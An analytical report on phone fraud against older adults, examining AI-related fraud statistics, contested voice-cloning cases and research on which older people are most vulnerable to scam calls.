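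Much of the fraud the survey counts, though, is misuse of bank cards and accounts, often by criminals who never speak to the victim. Older people may be safer from that because they use their cards in fewer places online. The survey is therefore good evidence that older people are not the main victims of fraud in general, but weak evidence about how they fare once they are on the phone with a scammer.

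### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan is the clearest case of older people being defrauded more often than younger people. Its National Police Agency separately counts what it calls special fraud, in which criminals use the phone or other remote contact to win a victim's trust and take money. The best-known version is the "it's me" call, Japan's equivalent of the grandparent scam. In 2023, people aged 65 and over were the victims in about 78% of special fraud cases. They make up about a third of Japan's adults, so an older person was roughly seven times as likely as a younger adult to be a recorded victim.

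That ratio is partly due to the scripts, because several kinds of special fraud work only on older people, such as the call from a supposed city official about a refund of medical costs. The count also covers only cases that reach the police. The share fell 13 points to about 65% in 2024, when callers posing as police officers were taking more money from younger people. A change in older people's ability to spot a lie is unlikely to explain so large a drop in one year.

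South Korea had the opposite pattern for some years. Up to 2023, most victims of callers who posed as prosecutors or police officers were in their twenties or younger, according to Korean police figures. Someone who has never dealt with a prosecutor may not know what a real one would ask for. By early 2025 this had changed, and people aged 50 and over made up about half of all voice phishing victims.

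Singapore's pattern is more like that of the United States. Its police have reported that most scam victims are under 50, while people aged 65 and over lose the most per person. These figures cover online scams as well as calls.

National figures cover different crimes, so the countries can't be ranked. But in both Japan and South Korea, the age of the typical victim has changed within a few years as criminals changed their stories. Who loses money most often seems to depend at least as much on whom the callers choose and what they say as on age.

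### Why callers choose older people

The best-supported reason for callers to target older people is their savings. Older people hold more wealth, and losses in the complaint data rise with each age group. The median loss for people aged 80 and over in 2024 was about four times that of people in their twenties, so a caller who succeeded a quarter as often with the older group would earn about the same per call. Impostor scams, in which people believe they are protecting their own money, earn callers more when the victim has more to protect.

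Some scams work mainly on older people. Only people with grandchildren can fall for a grandparent scam, and a call from a fake Medicare official has little relevance to a 30-year-old. Phone scams made up the largest share of the 2024 FTC reports in which older adults had lost no money. The callers usually posed as government agencies or well-known businesses, most often Medicare, Amazon and banks. The reports can't show how many of these calls older people receive compared with younger people, because older people are also more likely to report the ones they get.

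Landlines are a more doubtful explanation. US government health surveys have long found that older people are much more likely than younger people to have a landline, and a listed number with a name and address beside it is easy to find. But the FTC's published figures don't separate landlines from mobile phones, so they can't show whether having one raises anyone's risk.

The data also don't measure whether retired people are more likely to answer the phone on a weekday morning or to have time to stay on the line. This seems plausible, and it would help explain why calls still lead other methods among people over 80, but so would lower social media use in that age group.

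The evidence is firmer that criminals buy lists of likely victims. In January 2021 the US marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge after its employees sold consumer data to people running frauds aimed at older adults, according to the Justice Department. The case shows that names are bought and sold, and that the names of people who have answered one fraudulent offer are worth more than names chosen at random. But Epsilon's clients mainly used the post, so how phone scammers find their targets remains unclear from this case.

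Callers may also believe that older people are easier to fool. For fraud in general, US loss figures offer little support for that belief. It could be true for tech support and prize scams, or scammers could be aiming those scams at older people. Complaint data cannot show which explanation is right, because they record who lost money but not who answered the calls.

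## How much of this fraud involves AI?

In April 2026 the FBI published its first count of how many complaints about fraud and other internet crime refer to AI. Its complaint centre, IC3, received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints and reported losing $352 million. The FBI did not track references to AI in 2023 or 2024, so the count can't show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

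### What the AI-related complaints were about

Most of the money went to investment fraud. The FBI assigns each complaint one crime type, and the types most relevant to phone fraud make up a small part of the total.

| Type of AI-related complaint, all ages | Complaints | Losses | Share of AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% |
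| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% |
| Confidence and romance (includes family emergency scams) | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% |
| All other listed types | 5,781 | $87.8 million | 9.8% |
| No type shown | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 10.6% |

The FBI says victims lost "over $5 million" in 2025 to family emergency scams, which it calls distress scams. That is about 0.6% of AI-related losses. The figure appears in the FBI's chapter on AI, but it is unclear from the wording whether all these victims mentioned AI. If some did not, the share is smaller.

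The share from distress scams could also be somewhat larger. A fake kidnapping with a cloned voice might count as extortion, and cloned voices could also be used in tech support or government impersonation scams. Together with confidence and romance fraud, those types account for $48.5 million, or 5.4% of AI-related losses, though much of that probably involved no phone call. The listed types also fall $94.8 million short of the FBI's total, as the last row of the table shows. If a tenth of that gap came from distress scams, their share would rise to about 1.6%.

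### Did older adults' losses rise by 37% or 59%?

HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* repeats a widely quoted claim that Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion, "up 37% from 2024". The 37% is the increase in the number of complaints they filed, which reached 201,266. Their losses rose by 59%, according to the FBI. This is consistent with the Senate Aging Committee's figures, which put 2024 losses at $4.8 billion and the increase at nearly 60%.

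AI-related fraud, as the FBI counts it, can explain only a small part of the increase. Older adults lost about $2.9 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the $352 million lost in 2025 would account for only about an eighth of the rise.

### What the 4.5% can mean

AI-related complaints were 1.6% of those older adults filed with the FBI but accounted for 4.5% of the losses they reported. The average AI-related loss was about $112,000, compared with $38,500 across all their complaints. Losses of that size are more typical of investment scams than of scams in which the victim hands bail money to a courier.

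Two cases from the Senate Aging Committee are examples of these larger frauds. Steve Beauchamp, 82, lost more than $690,000 in retirement savings after watching a fake video of Elon Musk recommending an investment. His loss was about 46 times Sharon Brightwell's $15,000. Abigail Ruvalcaba, 66, sent over $81,000 to a scammer who used fake videos of a television actor. She also sold her flat and gave him most of the proceeds.

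Older adults filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses. Their complaints mentioned AI less often than other people's (1.6% compared with 2.4%). Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro cited an industry projection that generative AI could help push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, ConsumerAffairs reported. That is nearly twice what people of all ages reported losing to every kind of internet crime in 2025. The projection covers all fraud, only part of which would be due to AI, so it isn't comparable to the FBI's $893 million.

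### Why the count may be too low

Many victims can't tell whether AI was involved. Someone who pays a fake bank employee won't know whether an LLM wrote the script, and someone who hears a perfect clone of a relative's voice may believe the call was real until the relative turns up.

Most victims also never contact the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, found that victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement, 10% to the FTC and 55% to a bank. Phone fraud may be especially underreported in the FBI's figures, because the FBI describes IC3 as a place to report internet crime.

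Underreporting makes the dollar total too low, but it does not by itself change the 4.5%. If victims of AI-enabled fraud complain as often as other victims, both halves of the fraction shrink together. The share is wrong only if people misjudge whether AI was involved:

**true AI share = recorded AI share × p ÷ m**

p is the share of recorded AI-related losses in which criminals used AI, and m is the share of losses to AI-enabled fraud in which the victim mentioned AI. Nobody has measured either, so the values below are invented.

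| Really involved AI (p) | Victims who mentioned it (m) | True AI share of older adults' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 100% | 25% | 18% |

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment fraud with the more than $8 billion in all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the same gap would appear if every victim recognised AI and criminals used it in 7% of investment fraud by value.

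### Why the count may be too high

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the label does not require proof that the criminal used AI.

Under that definition, a complaint is AI-related if the victim writes that a fake trading platform promised profits from an "AI trading bot", even if the bot never existed. A complaint also counts if the victim mentions learning of the fraud from a chatbot. One Bay Area widow lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scheme before ChatGPT alerted her to the scam, according to a headline from the television station KGO. A complaint from her that mentioned ChatGPT would fit the FBI's definition.

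Most of the losses labeled as AI-related also involve cryptocurrency, which again suggests investment platforms more than phone calls. The FBI gives two figures for this overlap, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another, and does not explain the $83 million difference, which is many times larger than the total loss from distress scams.

In family emergency scams, the main source of error in estimating AI use is that victims misidentify voices, as people mistook strangers for relatives long before cheap voice cloning. A victim in 2015 who said "it sounded just like him" had no reason to mention AI, but a victim in 2026 who has seen news reports about voice cloning may well attribute the same experience to it.

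### Sharon Brightwell

FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* reports that Brightwell answered the phone in July 2025 and heard "her crying voice". The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman's car while texting and that the authorities had taken her phone, which explained the unfamiliar number. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025) reports instead that the number looked like her daughter's. A display showing the daughter's own number would point to spoofing and to a caller who had researched the family.

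After Brightwell paid, a second caller told her that the unborn child had died and that the family would agree not to sue in exchange for $46,000, according to The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell*.

The evidence for cloning is Brightwell's certainty that she heard her daughter's voice and her family's belief about how the scammers imitated it. The Nightly reports that the family "suspects" the scammers used videos from the daughter's social media. The daughter's fundraising page says that her voice was cloned, according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. None of these accounts mentions a recording of the call, a forensic test or a suspect's computer.

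Later accounts left out the doubt. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in a database of harm caused by AI, classifies the case as an AI incident because a newspaper article "explicitly states" that the voice was a clone. The Senate Aging Committee also states as fact that the voice was cloned, and links to the FOX 13 story. None of these sources added evidence to the family's account, so a reader who finds the case in a newspaper, an international database and a Senate report might wrongly think that three organisations had confirmed it.

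Another Florida case, from a few months earlier, shows that the script depends little on the technology. An 83-year-old woman got a call from "someone pretending to be her adult son", who said he had been in a car wreck and was in jail. A fake lawyer then took over, and she gave $8,600 to a courier, Local 10's *Taken for a fool* (2025) reported. The courier was a Lyft driver who knew nothing of the fraud, and the cameras in his car filmed him delivering the cash. Deputies used the video to identify a suspect and made an arrest. Investigators who trace the money to a suspect this way may also find the phone or computer used for the call, which is the most likely place to find proof of a voice clone.

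### Deborah Del Mastro

Del Mastro, 64, is the California mother who believed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. When she appeared before the Senate on 29 July 2026, the witness list in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) described her as a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". But her written testimony, *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), never mentions AI.

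A mother describes a call that began at 10:22 in the morning. A man said he had her daughter and asked, "does she have panic attacks?" Then she heard a voice crying, panicking and apologizing. "IT WAS HER VOICE", she writes. The man kept her on the line for five and a half hours while she and her husband sent $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200 to Mexico. About four hours in, the voice came back, sounding sad, and said she was sorry and loved her mother.

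Some of these details are consistent with a clone. The voice spoke twice, briefly, using words any daughter might say, and in her account it never answered a question. A scammer could have prepared both clips in advance. The second clip is better evidence of a clone, because an impostor's voice is harder to disguise when speaking quietly than when sobbing.

A woman working with the caller could have played the daughter. His question about panic attacks prepared Del Mastro for a voice distorted by panic, and by the time the voice returned she had believed the story for hours and had little reason to test it. The first clip would also have been hard to make with a method that copies emotion from the sample, unless the scammers had a recording of the daughter in distress or a tool that let them add distress.

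News reports differed in how firmly they attributed the voice to AI. On 24 May, Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, stated the cloning as fact and quoted anti-scam campaigner Erin West on how voice cloning works in general. Two days later, Leib (2026) had a more cautious headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* says that AI had "reportedly" mimicked the daughter. After the hearing, ConsumerAffairs wrote that the voice "was an AI-generated imitation". In October, Arshad (2026) stated the cloning as fact in the headline, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, while reporting that the police were still investigating.

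### How much does recognising the voice prove?

A mother's recognition of her daughter's voice is some evidence of cloning, but its strength depends on how common clones are in such calls and how easily a frightened parent accepts a stranger. Let c be the share of family emergency calls that use a clone, and s the chance that the victim accepts a stranger's voice. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, the median listener took a clone for the real person 83% of the time, so:

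**chance that the voice was a clone = (c × 0.83) ÷ (c × 0.83 + (1 − c) × s)**

The same listeners accepted a similar-sounding stranger 11% of the time. The table also tries 40%, an invented figure for someone in a panic.

| Share of calls using a clone (c) | Victim accepts a stranger 11% of the time | Victim accepts a stranger 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 19% |
| 50% | 88% | 67% |

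Both mothers probably heard a clone if half of such calls use one, but more likely than not they didn't if only a tenth do. Researchers can't estimate this share by counting victims who recognised a voice, because they would need to know the share already to judge how many of those victims heard a clone. A recording, an account at a cloning company or a file on a suspect's phone could settle a case without any assumption about the share.

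Fake videos leave better evidence than phone calls, which few people record. An investigator can replay the advertisement that fooled Beauchamp and compare it with genuine footage of Musk.

### Has one in four people met a cloned voice?

The claim that one in four people have experienced an AI voice scam comes from a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud. McAfee asked 7,054 adults online in seven countries, including India, Japan and the United States, whether they or someone they knew had experienced one. About 10% said it had happened to them, and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew.

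The 15% can't be read as a victimisation rate, because many people can know the same victim. Suppose that each person would hear about it if any of 20 friends and relatives received such a call. If x is the true rate, the share of people who know at least one victim is:

**1 − (1 − x)²⁰**

This reaches 15% when x is only 0.8%. People with larger circles would push the true rate lower.

The 10% is also hard to believe. McAfee reported that 77% of victims had lost money, which would mean that nearly 8% of adults had lost money to a cloned voice by April 2023, within months of cheap cloning services becoming widely available. Gallup found that 6% of US adults lost money to any kind of scam in 2025, and that 24% had done so at some point in adulthood. The surveys cover different countries, and McAfee's rate was much higher in India than elsewhere, but these differences are unlikely to explain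 the gap. Some respondents were probably describing ordinary impostors or robocalls.

A newer "one in four" figure and the claim that people over 55 lose $1,298 on average both appear to come from a 2026 consumer survey by Hiya, a company that sells call screening and voice-clone detection to phone networks. In that survey, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. The figure relies on people's own judgment that a call was a deepfake, and most of those who received one may have lost nothing.

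Even a small rate of false alarms could produce that result. Someone who answers 20 calls from strangers in a year and wrongly takes 1.5% of real voices for AI has a 26% chance of reporting at least one deepfake call (1 − 0.985²⁰). In laboratory tests, listeners have taken about a third of real voices for fakes. They knew that some clips were fake, so the rate on ordinary calls should be much lower, but it could still exceed 1.5%. Legitimate companies also use synthetic voices, which a respondent could reasonably describe as AI.

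The $1,298 is an average among people who lost money, so it does not show how many people did. The age group starts at 55, while the one in US fraud statistics starts at 60. A few large losses can also change the average substantially. If it came from 30 victims, adding one loss the size of Brightwell's to the total would raise it by $500. Gallup estimated an average personal loss of $4,371 from a few hundred victims of all kinds of scam, but its range for the true figure was $2,055 to $7,725.

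### The best survey so far

Gallup's survey comes closest to measuring victimisation. Gallup drew respondents from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers, defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and asked about the calendar year 2025. Banks, phone companies and technology firms paid for the survey through the Stop Scams Alliance. They have a stake in the subject, but Gallup published its questions and margins of error.

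Of 472 respondents who described a scam that had cost them or someone in their household money, 12% chose AI or a deepfake from a list of features it might have included. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be about 9% to 15%. Gallup notes that respondents had to judge this for themselves and that AI is hard to detect.

The 12% is more than five times the 2.2% of FBI complaints that mention AI. People are more likely to report something when an interviewer asks about it by name than to bring it up unprompted, as with surveys that list specific scams. Some of the people who say yes will be right and some will be guessing. The 12% also covers adults of all ages and every kind of contact, including fake shops and job offers, so it is not the share of phone scams that involve AI.

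Only 15% of the scams began with a phone call. If AI was as common in those scams as in the others, Gallup's 472 cases include about eight or nine AI-enabled scams that began with a call, and perhaps two or three of those victims were 60 or over. At that rate, researchers would have to survey about 200,000 people to find 100 older adults who had lost money in such a scam, and they would still be relying on the victims' own reports that AI was used.

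## Which older adults are most vulnerable?

Surveys have found too few victims of AI-generated calls to compare them with older people who hung up, so the evidence on individual risk comes from studies of ordinary fraud. Cognitive decline and low awareness of scams are the best-supported risk factors. Findings on loneliness conflict. Among people over 60, age, sex and education seem to make little difference to who falls for a scam.

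Most of this research relies on questionnaires, which can miss frauds that people forget, hide or never notice. One experiment avoids this problem by recording what older people did when a fake official called them.

### The Chicago experiment

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 644 older people in the Chicago area. In autumn 2021, they were contacted in the name of the US Retirement Protection Task Force, a fake agency invented for the study to copy a common fraud. The participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which has recruited older volunteers since 1997 and tests their memory and thinking every year. Their average age was 85.6, 78% were women and 92% were white. They had an average of 16 years of education, and 82 of them had dementia. An ethics board approved the deception, and the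 participants did not know about the test in advance.

Yu and colleagues sent everyone two letters about a month apart. The letters claimed that the agency had tried several times to reach them about a possible breach of their account, and told them to confirm their details on a freephone number or a website. The 223 people with email addresses on file got the same message by email. A live agent also tried twice to phone each person. When someone answered, the agent claimed there was suspicious activity on their account and asked whether they had authorised it, but did not use high-pressure tactics.

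The agent reached 125 people on the first attempt and 61 more on the second. Another 17 rang the freephone number themselves. Of these 203 people, 97 were sceptical and refused to cooperate, questioned the caller's motives or asked what the agency was. The other 106 cooperated.

| | Never spoke to the agent | Spoke and was sceptical | Spoke and cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
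| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy, out of 100 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Lack of scam awareness, 1 to 7 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Loneliness score | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Reported an earlier fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

Everyone got the same letters and the same attempts by phone, so these differences can't come from criminals targeting some people more than others.

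Yu and colleagues compared the three groups on 20 characteristics. At a 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance. Only the difference in scam awareness (p < 0.001) is still significant at a threshold strict enough to account for this. The evidence for financial literacy (p = 0.01) and dementia (p = 0.02) is weaker. When they excluded people with dementia, those who cooperated still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in literacy and cognitive scores were no longer significant.

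### Are older people "highly susceptible"?

Yu and colleagues call their numbers "astounding" and conclude that far more older people are at risk than surveys suggest. How alarming the results look depends on which group is counted, since 16% of everyone the agent tried to reach cooperated, compared with 52% of those who spoke to it.

"Cooperated" also covers a wide range of behaviour, including that of people who voiced no doubts and people who only told the agent that they had not changed their name or address. About 12% of the 644 shared personal information, and close to 5% (roughly 30 people) gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nobody was asked for money.

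Real criminals might deceive more people than the study did because, as Yu and colleagues point out, its agency was unknown, its agent was gentle and its volunteers were unusually well educated. However, people who have answered researchers' questions for years may be more willing than most to help an official-sounding caller.

Some of the 68.5% who never spoke to the agent were probably out, asleep or unwell, rather than suspicious of the call. If further calls had reached half of the 68.5%, and half of those reached had cooperated, about 110 more people would have cooperated, raising the share from 16% to about a third. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the people who never spoke to the agent were about as aware of scams as the sceptical group.

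FINRA's *These Behaviors Make You a Scam Target* reports a similar spread of responses in a survey of people of all ages who had reported a scam. Nearly half did not engage with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost no money, and 23% lost money.

Most of the older people in the experiment never got into a conversation with the fake official, who tried to reach them only twice. About half of those who did failed to question the caller. The experiment had no younger group, so it can't show that older people are more susceptible, and US complaint data suggest that they don't lose money more often than younger people.

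### Cognitive decline and dementia

Dementia had two opposite effects in the Chicago experiment, which become visible when Yu and colleagues' counts are split by diagnosis:

**with dementia: 19 of 82 spoke to the agent (23%), and 15 of those 19 cooperated (79%)**

**without dementia: 184 of 562 spoke to the agent (33%), and 91 of those 184 cooperated (49%)**

People with dementia were less likely to get into a conversation but more likely to cooperate once they did. Of the 19 who got into a conversation, 79% cooperated, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 91%. The overall risk of cooperating across two calls was almost the same, at 18% for people with dementia and 16% for everyone else. Still, the high rate of cooperation suggests that a person with dementia who answers the phone often is at much greater risk than the overall figures imply.

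Milder cognitive decline also seems to make older adults more vulnerable. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* followed more than 400 people without dementia for about five and a half years. Those whose thinking declined faster scored worse on a questionnaire about susceptibility to scams, even among the 334 with no diagnosed impairment. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* links lower cognition, older age and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease to falling for simulated scam emails. Participants did not know the emails were coming, so the study measured how they actually behaved, though with emails rather than phone calls.

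Brain scans provide similar evidence. USC Dornsife describes a study of people aged 52 to 83 with no signs of impairment. Those who scored as more vulnerable to financial exploitation had a thinner entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. The link was strongest in people aged 70 and over. The study measured vulnerability and cortical thickness only once, so it can't show which came first.

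Other studies suggest that the risk doesn't rise steadily as thinking gets worse. In the Japanese study *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, people with and without cognitive decline had similar average scores on a vulnerability scale, but among those with decline, people with better cognitive function scored as more vulnerable. In *Practical judgment in aging* (2026), a study of 93 people aged 60 to 90, people who had noticed their own memory slipping scored as more vulnerable than people with no complaints on one of two scales, while those with diagnosed mild impairment did not.

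One explanation is that people have fewer opportunities to be defrauded as their abilities decline. *Extended editorial* (2025) argues that mild and moderate dementia carry more fraud risk than severe dementia, because by the severe stage someone else usually manages the person's money. That person may then be a greater danger than outside scammers. The most dangerous period may therefore be the years when someone's judgment is failing but they still use their phone and bank card unsupervised.

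### Scam awareness and later dementia

The Rush researchers measure scam awareness by asking people to rate five statements on a seven-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. According to the Penn Memory Center, one statement is about answering every call, even from strangers, and another is about having difficulty ending a telemarketer's call. The measure therefore covers phone habits as well as knowledge about fraud.

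In a 2019 study, Patricia Boyle and her colleagues at Rush gave the questionnaire to 935 people without dementia and then tested them every year for an average of six years. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* reports that 152 developed Alzheimer's dementia and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment. Autopsies of the 264 who died showed more Alzheimer's changes in the brains of people with low scam awareness. Rush University says low awareness doubled the risk of both conditions, but Rapaport reports increases of 56% for Alzheimer's and 47% for mild impairment.

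2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* noted that nobody had checked the questionnaire against real victimisation. The Chicago experiment later partly tested this, and found that people with low awareness were more likely to cooperate with the fake agent. Low awareness seems to mainly affect what people do during the call, since those who never spoke to the agent scored about the same as the sceptics, even though one of the questionnaire's statements is about answering the phone.

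Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, repeated the exercise with 1,092 people, of whom 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Their model estimates how much earlier a diagnosis comes for each extra point on the questionnaire:

**average age at diagnosis = A × e^(−0.039 × score)**

A person who scores 3.6 is less aware than about 90% of participants. The formula puts their average age at diagnosis at about 90.9 years, compared with 98.2 for a person who scores 1.6, because a two-point increase in score multiplies that age by e^(−0.078), or about 0.925.

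The seven-year gap depends heavily on the model, because only 17% of participants had a diagnosis by the end, at an average age of 89.5, and few people live to 98. The direction of the result is more certain, since Boyle and colleagues found nearly the same effect after adjusting for cognitive scores, sex and education, and again among the 770 people whose thinking was intact at the start.

Boyle and colleagues interpret low scam awareness as an early sign of brain changes that weaken judgment before memory tests detect a problem. If so, some of the people most at risk have no diagnosis, and neither they nor their families have a reason to take precautions. The questionnaire is not accurate enough to predict dementia in an individual, and many people answer every call because they are polite or are expecting one from a doctor.

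### Loneliness and living alone

US postal inspectors sometimes intercept envelopes on their way to fraudsters and return the money. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, used the return addresses to survey people known to have answered mail scams. They wrote to 4,081 households to ask how often people had paid scammers in the past year, and analysed replies from 823 people aged 60 or over.

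Each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more reported incidents, so a person who often felt lonely in all three ways the survey covered would report about twice as many as someone who hardly ever did (1.46² ≈ 2.1). But living with others, seeing friends and family more often, and asking trusted people for advice about money made no difference.

*Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared what victims reported with a better source of data, the payments that inspectors had recorded. Lonely people reported more fraud, but loneliness did not predict the number of recorded payments, while having less contact with other people did. Lonely people may remember or admit more incidents, or lose money in ways that don't go through the post.

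Loneliness made no difference in the Chicago experiment either, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, surveyed 342 Israelis aged 60 or over and found that strong social support weakened the link between loneliness and vulnerability. That survey took all its measurements at a single point in time and did not record actual fraud. FINRA reports that socially isolated people were more likely to lose money after a scammer contacted them.

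These results would be consistent if loneliness mattered mostly in scams that offer company or a prize, where the scammer becomes someone to talk to, and less in scams based on fear, such as a false alarm about a Social Security number. DeLiema and colleagues say that nobody has yet properly tested whether loneliness raises the risk from fear-based scams, the kind most likely to involve a phone call.

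### Money, education and financial literacy

Wealth mainly increases how much a person can lose, though having little money may increase how often they pay. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, people who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more incidents than those who were confident they could. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) had earlier linked fraud to lower non-housing wealth in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of people over 50. Because fraud makes people poorer, surveys like these can't show which came first. In the Chicago experiment, income had no detectable effect on who cooperated.

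How people feel about their finances may predict fraud better than how much money they have. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used six questions from the 2018 Health and Retirement Study, such as how often people felt anxious about financial decisions and whether anyone had talked them into spending money. In 2022, 12.5% of those with the highest scores reported having been a victim of fraud since 2018, compared with 1.9% of those with the lowest. Because people answered the questions before the fraud was reported, this is stronger evidence than a one-off survey.

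The sample was small, though, with 304 people and 19 victims. The high-scoring group contained 12 of the victims and 84 people who reported no fraud, so a bank using the questions to decide whom to watch would raise seven false alarms for every victim it found. The average participant was 62, so many were under 60. The question about being talked into spending comes close to asking whether the person had already been a victim.

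Findings on whether education affects vulnerability are mixed. In the 2018 analysis, better-educated people reported more fraud. Boyle and colleagues found that people with less education scored as slightly more susceptible (r = −0.18), but education accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. Education made no significant difference in the Chicago experiment, the survey of mail fraud victims or the 2026 analysis. Educated people may be better at recognising that they were defrauded, which would raise the rate of fraud they report in surveys.

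The evidence for financial literacy is slightly stronger. The sceptics in Chicago scored about seven points higher on a 100-point scale than the people who cooperated, and FINRA found that low literacy was associated with losing money. Knowing how pensions or interest work probably helps most when the scammer's story contains something to check, such as an unlikely return or a government agency that asks for gift cards.

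### Sex, race and ethnicity

Whether men or women seem more at risk depends on the measure. Men reported more fraud in the 2018 analysis and scored only 0.09 points higher on the susceptibility questionnaire. Among the mail fraud victims, women made more recorded payments, but men and women reported about the same number of incidents. In Chicago, 55% of the women who spoke to the agent cooperated (85 of 155), compared with 44% of the men (21 of 48), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

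Race and ethnicity remain poorly studied. More than 90% of the volunteers in the two Rush studies were white. In the Chicago experiment, nine of the 13 Black participants who spoke to the agent cooperated, but that group is too small to support a conclusion. About half of the respondents to the survey of mail fraud victims were white. White victims reported about 15% fewer incidents than others, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance and the inspectors' records did not confirm it. Any real gap might come from scammers targeting particular communities, which the survey could not test because it did not measure how many solicitations each person received.

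### Poor health, earlier fraud and very old age

People with depression reported more fraud in the 2018 analysis, but depressive symptoms made no difference in the Chicago study. Part of the link probably arises because fraud contributes to depression. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* (2026), a review, describes lower well-being and social withdrawal among victims, sometimes after modest losses. The 2018 analysis, however, found no measurable effect of fraud on health. It is unclear whether poor health makes people easier to defraud, although illness may keep them at home by the phone.

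Earlier victimisation is a much stronger warning sign. Postal inspectors gave DeLiema and colleagues 16,903 usable return addresses from intercepted envelopes. These belonged to only 2,857 households, which had sent an average of nearly six payments each in 17 months. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) analysed databases that investigators had seized from fraudsters and found 10,000 people who had paid between 82 and 562 times each. Their average age was 78. *Who's at Risk and Why?* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025) studied 8,151 people aged 57 or over in China and found that earlier fraud was associated with greater exposure, more victimisation and larger losses.

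This pattern could arise because criminals trade lists of people who have paid, or because some people have traits that make them easier to persuade every time. Some victims may learn from the experience. In Chicago, 7 of the 19 earlier fraud victims who spoke to the agent cooperated (37%), compared with about 54% of the others, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The databases also cover payments by post, and a person who answers 82 letters may not behave the same way on the phone.

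Very old victims clearly lose more money. In 2023 the FTC reported a median loss of $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, and $804 for people in their 70s. It is less clear whether they also pay more often. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, used fraudsters' records on nearly a million people and found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s. Older participants also scored worse on the Rush questionnaire (r = 0.32).

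But age made no difference in the Chicago experiment, or in the number of incidents that mail fraud victims over 60 reported. The 2026 analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.01 for each year of age, with a range from 0.96 to 1.07. For two people 20 years apart, the older person's odds of being defrauded could be anywhere from less than half to nearly four times the younger person's, which is too wide a range to show whether risk rises or falls with age. Age itself may matter less than the things that become more common with it, such as dementia.

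### Which risk factors should carry over to AI-generated calls?

No experiment has tested these factors on AI-generated calls, so the answers in this table are inferences from how older people respond to human callers.

| Factor | Where it seems to act | AI caller posing as an official | Cloned voice of a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scam awareness | Engagement | Should carry over | Probably matters less |
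| Cognitive decline | Engagement, though severe decline may limit contact | Should carry over | Should carry over |
| Low financial literacy | Engagement, on weak evidence | Should carry over | Probably matters little |
| Loneliness | Payment, on conflicting evidence | Could matter more | Could matter less |
| Earlier victimisation | Exposure, and perhaps payment | Should carry over | Depends on whether criminals know the family |
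| Wealth | Amount lost | Should carry over | Should carry over |

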